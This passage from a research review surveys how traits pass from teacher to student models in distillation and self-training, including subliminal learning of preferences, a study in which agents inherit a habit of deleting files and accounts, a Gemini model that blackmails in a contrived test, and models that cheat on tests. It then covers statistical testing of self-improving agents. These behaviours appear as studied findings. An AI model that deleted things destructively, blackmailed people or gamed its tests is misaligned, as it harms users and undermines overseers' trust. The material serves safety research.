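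Dixit concludes that the harmful intent had spread through the whole run. The tool names in the cleaned runs looked ordinary, but the order of the calls might still reflect a plan whose harmful part was missing. But Gemini wrote the harmless runs separately, so they may differ from the cleaned ones in length or choice of tools, and that difference might matter more than intent. The leaking rates come from a single prompt, and none of the trained models schemed in another set of tests, so the effect may be narrow. Scores on standard safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts for all the trained models, so they could not have been used to identify the worst ones.

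### Subliminal learning

Text about tests or processes has some connection with cheating or sabotage, but in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can carry over through data with no apparent connection to it. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those answers, without the system prompt, and asked for its favourite animal. The copy named owls much more often than before fine-tuning, while copies trained on numbers from a model without the owl prompt did not.

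The same thing happened with other animals, with trees, and with program code instead of numbers. A harmful trait also carried over. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They had it write out its reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and that a judge considered harmless. A student trained on what remained still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

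They also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. Let $J_x$ describe how the model's output on input $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x \Delta_T$. If the student takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

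$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J_x^\top J_x\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \|J_x \Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The last expression can't be negative, whatever the input is. A step that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's numbers therefore also moves its weights towards the teacher's weights, or at worst neither towards nor away from them. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls through a small gradient step, the student's step also improves the student's performance on that owl training.

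A model with two weights shows how training on number answers can also pass on a fondness for owls. Suppose the model's answer to a number prompt is the first weight plus half the second, and its fondness for owls is the second weight. The teacher and student have the same first weight, but the teacher's second weight is 1 higher, so its number answers are 0.5 higher. A gradient step that closes this gap raises the student's first weight by 0.4 and its second by 0.2. The student now gives the same number answers as the teacher, and the difference in their fondness for owls has shrunk by a fifth, because the number answers and the fondness both depend on the second weight.

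The theorem covers one small step and gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, since otherwise the teacher's change $\Delta_T$ refers to a different network. Consistent with this, training Qwen2.5 on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no reliable effect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

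In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filter missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers identifies the trait behind them no better than chance.

### How far the effect reaches

Later papers differ on how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts mostly like a single *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers gives the student a closely aligned vector, and cancelling that vector removed more than half of the trait. Traits that a steering vector couldn't produce directly, such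 as a love of giraffes, didn't pass to the student. This also explains why numbers carry traits poorly between different models, which represent the same concept in different directions.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on instead of all its weights, and the add-on's size is set by its *rank*. Qwen2.5-7B named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 22.0% after training at rank 256. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 model's rate fell from 50.4% with the prompt used in training to 12.9% with an empty one.

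In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also found some transfer between models that didn't share starting weights. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted how many were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

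| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can therefore transfer between models that don't share starting weights, but the effect is many times stronger when teacher and student are the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after training had gone on long enough to damage the student's language ability.

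In on-policy distillation, by contrast, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In the main comparison of small models, using the same model as teacher and student did not consistently increase transfer. One reason is that the teacher's probabilities contain information that its text does not. Even where the text contains no animal, a teacher with this preference gives "bear" a slightly higher probability as the next word. When Tang, Anand and Paulo left the animal names out of the loss, transfer dropped sharply, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

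Blocking one channel for a trait may only redirect the signal. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) fixed the particular values that carried a trait, but the students still differed depending on their teacher. In one pair, the raven teacher's students even moved towards snails.

### A preference for deleting

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) extended the idea to agents. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete a file or an account, until it deleted things by habit. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks such as reading files. They discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean", or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

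They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file that it could delete but where archiving or flagging would also work. In one version the student only wrote a plan, and in another it could first investigate by calling tools over several turns. For comparison, they trained two more teachers, one on random harmless tasks and one on the original 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action.

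| Agent | Chose destruction first, plan only | Chose destruction first, with tools | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Some of the effect in the first column comes from students copying how quickly their teachers act, not from copying deletion. The fine-tuned teachers write short plans that commit to one action immediately, and their students do the same. When an agent can investigate first, the students of the two harmless teachers choose a destructive action about as rarely as the untrained model does, but the student of the deleting teacher still chooses one in a quarter of cases.

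The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs with different random seeds gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the plan-only test. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the average rose from 16.2% before training to 25.5%, but one of the three runs ended below the untrained model. Transfer to a different model is therefore possible but much less certain. On the few tasks that explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always complied.

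A language model audited the remaining plans and found only one other suspicious plan in 1,200. Removing it didn't lower the average. The plans that survived the filter looked more cautious than the reversible-action teacher's, so a student that copied the visible choice of actions should have become safer.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself may carry information. It removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the other teachers'. In each run, 8 to 38 of the 60 original tasks disappeared from the data, and which ones disappeared depended on where the teacher tended to delete. Inspecting plans one at a time could not reveal this pattern. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because larger Qwen teachers lost little data to it and still passed on the habit. At 14 billion parameters, for instance, the student chose destruction first 33.1% of the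 time, up from 3.8%.

### Switching the teacher on a few hundred prompts

The clearest comparison between removing data and replacing it comes from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2026, they looked for the source of three odd traits in Gemini 3 Flash:

- *Date confusion*: the model doubts that it is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- *Blackmail*: it blackmails someone in a highly contrived test scenario.
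- *Negative emotion*: it expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

One experiment tested whether date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion depend on the teacher, the model that writes the training answers. The version of Gemini 3 Flash from before fine-tuning was trained on answers to 10,000 random prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. Only the teacher changed between runs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model showed date confusion and blackmail. When the answers came from Olmo's original training data, which other open models had written, it showed little of either. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave results similar to Olmo's. Negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher but fell when the prompts changed, so it probably has another cause.

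The team then looked for small groups of prompts that affected these traits. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on those prompts alone removed the date confusion, and using Gemini's answers on those prompts and Olmo's on all the others produced the confusion. But dropping the 734 prompts and training on Gemini's other 9,266 answers left it almost as strong as before. The 540 role-play prompts showed the same pattern for blackmail.

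A developer using a filter would normally drop the date prompts. This removes the examples of confusion but puts nothing in their place, so how the model treats dates depends on everything else it learned from Gemini. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's gives the model examples of how to treat dates.

Blackmail was easier to induce than date confusion. Training on almost any small group of Gemini answers made it more common, including a group of 89 answers from a dataset of harmful requests. The researchers think that Gemini's readiness to play a role may be the trait that actually transfers. They call these results preliminary and chose the groups of prompts by guesswork, so a different grouping might work just as well.

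### What each explanation predicts

The results of these experiments may have different causes. Four explanations have come up so far, and they imply different outcomes when developers change the data or the student.

| Explanation | Drop the suspect examples | Train an unrelated model | Have another teacher answer the suspect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild traces of the behaviour remain in the text | The trait fades as the filter gets stricter | It still passes | It fades |
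| A subliminal signal runs through all the text | It fades only as fast as the data shrinks | Little or nothing passes | It fades only in proportion to the text replaced |
| The student infers what kind of agent wrote the data | It survives, because the other examples suggest the same kind of agent | It still passes | It fades if the new answers don't fit that kind of agent |
| The data leave the behaviour open | It survives, because the student falls back on earlier habits | It depends on the student's habits, whoever the teacher is | It fades if the new answers fill the gap |

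A purely subliminal signal doesn't explain the Google DeepMind results well. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, and replacing 7% of the text should have weakened such a signal by about 7%. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that traits can pass between unrelated models, which weakens the first argument but not the second. The explanation that the data leave the behaviour open is also insufficient by itself, because even without the date prompts, the outcome depended on who had answered the remaining ones. A mixture of mild traces and inference about the writer seems most likely, but the Google DeepMind team couldn't separate the two.

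Mild traces best explain the 146 honest solutions, whose reasoning often mentioned tests, but they can't explain the number sequences. Dixit's results are also evidence against a subliminal signal, because Gemini wrote the runs and Llama learned from them. The deletion habit is the hardest to explain because it passed most strongly between copies of one model, as a subliminal signal would, but it sometimes passed to Qwen too.

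### Changing the demonstrator or the training prompt

A stricter filter is unlikely to work if nobody can find what carries the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of keeping a planted trait out of a model and found that filtering single tokens was less reliable than the alternatives when the trait was broad and diffuse.

Developers can instead change the demonstrator. The Google DeepMind results suggest that they needn't replace the whole dataset and can have a model without the fault answer only the prompts where it is most likely to show. The demonstrator's instructions also matter. Gemini's runs did less harm when it wrote them as harmless from the start, so generating new runs under a clean prompt is better than repairing runs generated under a bad one.

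Inoculation prompting, which Khalifa and colleagues tried in Countdown-Code, adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompt during training only. The case study with GPT-4o-mini did the reverse, including the instruction to cheat when the model wrote the data and removing it for training.

In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but often still in capitals. They explain this in terms of the cloning loss. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, a Spanish answer adds little to the loss, so training does little to change the model's general behaviour. Without the prompt, a Spanish answer is unlikely and adds more to the loss, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is for the model to answer in Spanish whatever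 the prompt.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against cheating. They trained Qwen2-7B on solutions that all passed one visible test by returning a fixed value. When the training prompt asked for code that works only on that test, the trained model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than when it was trained without that request. Two of the four prompts left the model better than it was before training, although every training example was a cheat. The model could still learn from these examples how to follow instructions and write valid code. Irrelevant instructions worked much worse.

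The prompt's wording matters a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several prompts on the untrained model and choosing the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. Across four tests, the correlation between the amount of unwanted behaviour a prompt produced and its benefit ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. This method fails if no prompt produces the behaviour, as happened with Qwen2-7B. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports the same difficulty with harmful advice, possibly because the untrained models refused to give it.

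Inoculation also requires developers to know what they want to prevent. Tan and colleagues found early signs that it limits subliminal learning, but a developer who doesn't know that the teacher loves owls can't write the prompt. Inoculation also hides a trait more than it removes it. After inoculation, a model trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers when its prompt mentioned code security, even if the prompt told it to write *secure* code. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation on data without the unwanted behaviour caused no significant loss in task performance, though one model became worse at following instructions in general.

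Developers can also test the student for the teacher's known faults, whatever the data look like. These experiments suggest several ways that such a test could miss something:

- It may use a different system prompt from the one in training. The wolf preference almost vanished when the prompt changed.
- It may look only for the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour can also make related colours more popular with the student.
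- It may use tasks with one clearly right action. The deletion habit showed mainly when the agent had a free choice.
- It may cover only one training run. A developer who saw just the 8.8% run would have badly underestimated the deletion habit.

### When the agent is its own teacher

An agent that trains on its own runs always shares its starting weights with its teacher, and subliminal transfer is strongest under that condition. How much this matters depends on which weights the developers start each round from.

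If a self-evolving agent continues training from its latest version, the teacher and student start as the same model. $\Delta_T$ in the theorem is then zero, and the student picks up nothing new from the teacher. Any bad trait the model already has remains, and filtering the runs does not guarantee that training will remove it.

If developers restart from the original model, as STaR did, the starting weights are free of any trait that the agent picked up in later rounds. But the agent that wrote the new training data is the original model plus the changes from those rounds, exactly as in the theorem. Training on its runs can therefore move the fresh copy back towards the trait, even if every run passes the filter. Developers may need to drop more than the visibly bad runs before retraining. If an agent turns out to have learned to cheat in round three, the safest course is to discard *all*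 the runs it has produced since then, which is possible only if developers have recorded which version produced each run.

Traits can also carry over from prompts and memories. Rationalization, the hidden instructions in Strategically Diverse Sampling and the notes in Retrospective Self-Distillation all give the agent some text while it produces or scores a run, and withhold that text from the student. This is how the loop teaches the agent something new. In the same way, GPT-4o-mini picked up the effect of an instruction to cheat, and another student picked up a love of owls from a sentence it never read. If an agent's stored strategies make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, training on its ordinary, successful repair work could build that tendency into its weights. Nobody has tested this yet, and the experiments in this section all trained a student only once, so they don't show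 whether such traits grow or fade over several rounds.

A self-training agent has no other demonstrator to switch to, but developers can approximate one. They can have an earlier version that passed its tests redo the tasks where the fault appears, or have the current version redo them without the suspect notes in its prompt. The Google DeepMind experiment suggests that it is worth paying for a different model's demonstrations on those few hundred tasks, even if the agent supplies all the rest.

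## Testing whether the agent improved

In the Retrospective Self-Distillation experiments, the RFT baseline raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 62.9% to 66.9%. ALFWorld has two evaluation sets, of 140 and 134 tasks, so a rise of four points means 11 more tasks solved. If each agent attempts every task once, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.629 \times 0.371}{274} + \frac{0.669 \times 0.331}{274}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}.$$

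Two equally good agents would have scores that differ by four points or more about a third of the time. The published figures are averages of three training runs, which reduces the noise, but many claims of self-improvement are based on one run of each agent.

### Paired tests and repeated runs

A paired test compares the two agents task by task and uses only the tasks on which their results differ. Suppose the new agent solves 16 tasks that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one solved, a net gain of 11. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 2.7% of the time. If the new agent instead gains 41 tasks and loses 30, the net gain is still 11, but equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time.

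This tests one trained agent. Another run of the same method would collect different successes and produce a different agent, so a claim about the method needs several training runs. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own mathematics solutions three times with each of two filters. Keeping solutions with the right answer, as STaR does, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points every time. Keeping solutions that agreed with the model's most common answer changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, so a single run could have made this filter look useful or harmful.

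Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, calculate how many runs a comparison needs. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the score when one agent repeats the test, and $\tau$ the standard deviation in true quality between agents from separate runs of the same method. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

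$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{2.8}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$$

runs. For a difference of 3.4 points, that comes to about 5 runs on SpreadsheetBench, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench. The figure of 3.4 points is the median lead over the best competitor in 171 results from nine papers on self-evolving agents. Only six of those results averaged more than one run. These estimates come from methods that change an agent's prompts, memories or tools and leave its weights alone, so training may need more runs or fewer.

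### Task order and unclear tasks

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three web-browsing benchmarks. They ran each agent three times with GPT-5-mini. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The spread between runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons, which is suggestive but not conclusive because a spread estimated from three runs is very noisy.

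Task order made a larger difference. WebArena's default order starts with easier tasks, and ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent without a memory in that order, which is within the noise. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points below that agent. An agent that starts with hard tasks has few successes to learn from, and what it stores early on can mislead it for the rest of the run.

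Some bad lessons came from unclear tasks. A user with a teeth-grinding problem asked the agent to show something that could help. The correct response in the benchmark was to show a product from the shop, but the agent advised seeing a dentist. After failing, it stored a lesson about gathering patient details before giving medical guidance. The model that wrote the lessons also lacked clear information that the agent could only use a browser, so it kept recommending programming interfaces. Giving this model the scoring rules, the website's error messages and a clearer description of the environment raised success in one shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% scored by the agent without a memory.

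### Lucky draws

A loop that tries many changes and keeps each one that beats the current score will appear to make progress even if no change helps. If all versions are equally good, the newest of $i$ scores is the highest with probability $1/i$. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) adds up these probabilities and finds that a loop accepts an average of 2.9 useless changes out of 25, or 4.2 out of 99. After 99 proposals, the reported gain averages about 2.5 standard errors. On 100 tasks with a 50% success rate, one standard error is 5 points, so the agent would appear to improve by more than 12 points. The calculation assumes independent errors. Scoring every version on the same tasks makes the errors correlated, which reduces the false gain.

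Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates scores when models rewrite their own instructions. Each loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small selection set, and the researchers also scored the result on 600 other questions. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. Choosing the best of several trained checkpoints on the benchmark used for the final result introduces the same bias.

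Zeng and colleagues found that the agents' own scores on Terminal-Bench rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points during 16 runs of two methods. When the researchers retested the same versions with eight attempts per task, the change ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

One possible reason is that the loop never produced anything better. To check, they had a model write 100 *skills* (written instructions for the agent) and tested each skill 16 times on ten new tasks. The best skill scored 8.3 points above the average, but luck alone could put the best of 100 nearly that far ahead. After allowing for luck, choosing the best skill for each task still added about 3.3 points. Better skills therefore existed, but the usual selection rules picked the better of two skills only about half the time. Those rules were unlikely to do well because they used just one or two attempts per skill.

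Some reported gains were too large to be luck but came mostly from flaws in the grading. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the gain exceeded three points, and found that adding one sentence to the original prompt typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually helped because of a quirk in the grading, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After the researchers fixed the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A paired test would not have revealed the problem, because the agent did score higher.

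### Controls that isolate learning

An agent that has practised has also made more attempts, so a fair comparison gives the unpractised agent the same number of attempts without letting it update. Wang and colleagues did this in SEAR by comparing one long session with the best of three fresh attempts, each a third as long. On RoboLab, their hardest set of simulated robot tasks, the two models that usually succeeded within 40 minutes did slightly better with the three short attempts, while the three slower models did 5 to 24 points better with the long session. Hu and Tang found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) that evolving a harness doesn't consistently beat making more attempts on the same budget.

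A test also needs to compare experience from different sources. In SEAR, GPT-5.6-sol solved 46.9% of RoboLab tasks with no saved experience, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with another model's. Testing it only with its own would have suggested that saved experience did not help on these tasks.

When an agent trains on its own runs, developers can test whether extra training alone explains the improvement by replacing the new runs with copies of the original demonstrations, as in the game experiments. To test the filter, they can train a second agent on randomly chosen runs from the same batch. If it improves just as much, the filter contributed nothing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* recommends running the loop with shuffled feedback to measure how much apparent progress the loop shows when there is nothing to learn.

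The final test should include task families the agent never trained on, and conditions that differ from training. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) tested the playbook method ACE on spreadsheet tasks. Practice on clean tasks raised the score on clean tests from 79.6% to 90.0%. On two kinds of noisy tests, the practised agent scored 77.5% and 78.8%, while the original agent scored 83.8% and 82.5%. The ten-point gain clearly didn't carry over to the noisy tests, but differences of a few points mean little here because the original agent unexpectedly did better with noise than without.

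### Learning unfamiliar rules

When an agent improves at shopping websites, it may be recalling what it learned in pretraining rather than learning from its runs. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 20 new text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one, the player earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. The agent plays each game five or ten times and can use experience from earlier plays, but its weights stay fixed. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between plays while the rules stay the same.

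The table shows the average score over all plays and the gain from the early plays to the late ones. Scores are normalised because the games use different scales.

| What the agent carries forward | Kimi K3: average | Kimi K3: gain | Claude Opus 5: average | Claude Opus 5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier plays | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
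| Reflections on each play (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| A rewritten prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Workflows from successes only (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

The control in the first row carries nothing forward, so it can't learn between plays. Its gain of −5.1 shows how far the gain can move by chance. The gain can also be small when an agent learns quickly. With Kimi K3, EvoTest gained almost nothing between early and late plays, but its average was 16 points above the control's.

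Complete records worked best for Kimi K3. Li and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can go back to the evidence when an early conclusion proves wrong. After one failed recipe in a gem-making game, EvoTest wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With Claude Opus 5, however, complete records had no clear advantage over reflections or EvoTest. Among the methods that kept any information, the one that learned only from successes did worst. In an unfamiliar game, successes are rare and failures contain much of the information about the rules.

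The best human player reached a peak score of 84.3, ahead of the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, at 80.1. But the researchers picked that player by peak score, and the top three players averaged 79.1, so the claim that people still lead depends on one player's score.

### Where experience fails to become ability

A rising score doesn't show which part of an agent's play improved. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, traced this in Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. They ask five questions about whatever an agent has stored:

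1. Does it reach the agent's decisions?
2. Does it change the agent's moves by more than chance?
3. Are the changed moves better?
4. Do the improvements survive when the rest of the system is running?
5. Do later versions add to them without losing them?

The first "no" answer shows where learning broke down. When three well-known systems evolved with the same model, learning broke down at a different point in each.

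Reflexion, which writes notes about past games, failed the third question. Over 1,756 test positions, its share of good moves rose from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%. The whole rise came from playing fewer illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. Among its legal moves, the share of good ones fell from 16.0% to between 11.6% and 14.5%.

Voyager, which writes small programs as skills, failed the fourth. It learned to build winning positions in all 20 games against the strongest opponent, but lost every game because its main program checked whether to block the opponent before checking whether it could win. The 20 games followed only four sequences of moves, so the losses are repeated examples of the same bug.

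The third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own playing code. Its starting program won all 20 games against that opponent. Its third version won 19, but the next three versions on the main line won 9, 0 and 0. Yet the system's own score more than doubled over the whole evolution. Each system evolved only once, which is enough to show that these failures happen but not how often.

### Accepting and undoing updates

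Developers usually accept an update if it scores higher than the old version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this rule with a betting test. The test starts with a stake of 1 and counts only tasks where the two versions get different results. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time the new version wins and by 0.5 each time the old one does, and accepts the update as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the developers check the result.

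Eight wins in a row are enough to pass. In the ALFWorld example, 16 wins and 5 losses end at $1.5^{16} \times 0.5^5 \approx 20.5$, which just passes, while 41 wins and 30 losses end near 0.015, which is far too low. In an experiment where no real improvement was available, accepting every change that scored higher let through 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE let through fewer than one.

The 5% applies to each update, so 100 useless updates could still produce about five false acceptances. Developers who plan to test 20 updates can keep the risk for the whole run at 5% by raising the threshold from 20 to 400, which takes 15 wins in a row. The guarantee fails if the test tasks were also used to shape the update, or if the developers test only the best of several candidates.

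Strict rules can also reject real improvements. In Hu and Tang's preregistered experiments, none of the three stricter rules reliably beat accepting every update that scored higher, when compared over a whole run. A standard paired test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one task. With 16 questions, an update needs at least five wins to pass such a test, or seven if it has one loss, so the test rejects most modest improvements. Adding test questions helps more reliably than making the rule stricter. Going from 16 to 256 questions raised a small model's real gain on that task from 13.7 to 24.2 points, although it made no clear difference in grade-school mathematics.

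It also helps to set aside an audit set that never influences which updates the loop accepts. Hu and Tang found that scoring the agent's first and current versions on 64 audit questions removed the average bias from the reported gain. It cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

Developers should also compare each new version with the best version so far. If they compare it only with the previous version and tolerate a one-point drop as noise, ten updates can lower the score by ten points without any of them failing. Rolling back requires saving every version's weights, prompts and stored runs together. In the Gomoku lineage, going back to version three would have recovered the 19 wins, but developers relying on the system's own score would have had no reason to do so.

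### What to measure in each round

Developers should first run every measurement twice on the unchanged agent, because the difference shows how large a change noise can produce. When Xu and colleagues did this with 128 attempts per problem, the untrained model appeared to have learned 7 of the 25 competition problems it hadn't solved in the first run. With a much larger baseline and a stricter test, self-training improved the model's results on at most two of the 22 problems it had almost never solved, while training on a stronger model's solutions improved its results on 8 to 11 of them.

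Average success can also hide losses. In one STaR run on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model no longer reliably solved 106 problems that it had solved before. An untrained model tested in the same way typically lost eight problems. Small safety tests can mislead too. An apparent ten-point drop in refusals on 10 prompts disappeared when the researchers used 50.

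| Measurement | How to take it before and after a round | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Old and new agents attempt the same held-out tasks, including unfamiliar families | A rise beyond the noise means better performance. A rise only on familiar tasks suggests that the agent learned those tasks or the grader's quirks. |
| Coverage at large $k$ | Share of tasks solved at least once in, say, 64 attempts | A rise suggests that new tasks have come within reach. A fall while success rises means that the agent is narrowing. |
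| Old abilities | Tasks that earlier versions solved, plus a few unrelated benchmarks | A fall points to forgetting, or to a new component that overrides an old one. |
| Cheating rate | A stricter check on runs that passed, plus tasks with no honest solution | A rise means that the filter accepts cheats. Roll back, and discard the runs collected since the cheating began. |
| Refusal of harmful tasks | Several hundred harmful requests and some harmless ones, with the agent's memory loaded | Fewer refusals of harmful requests mean that the agent has become less safe. More refusals of harmless ones mean that it has become too cautious. |
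| Variety of strategies | Number of different approaches among successful runs at the same task | A fall leaves later rounds less to select from. A rise in the training data alone doesn't show that the agent has become more varied. |
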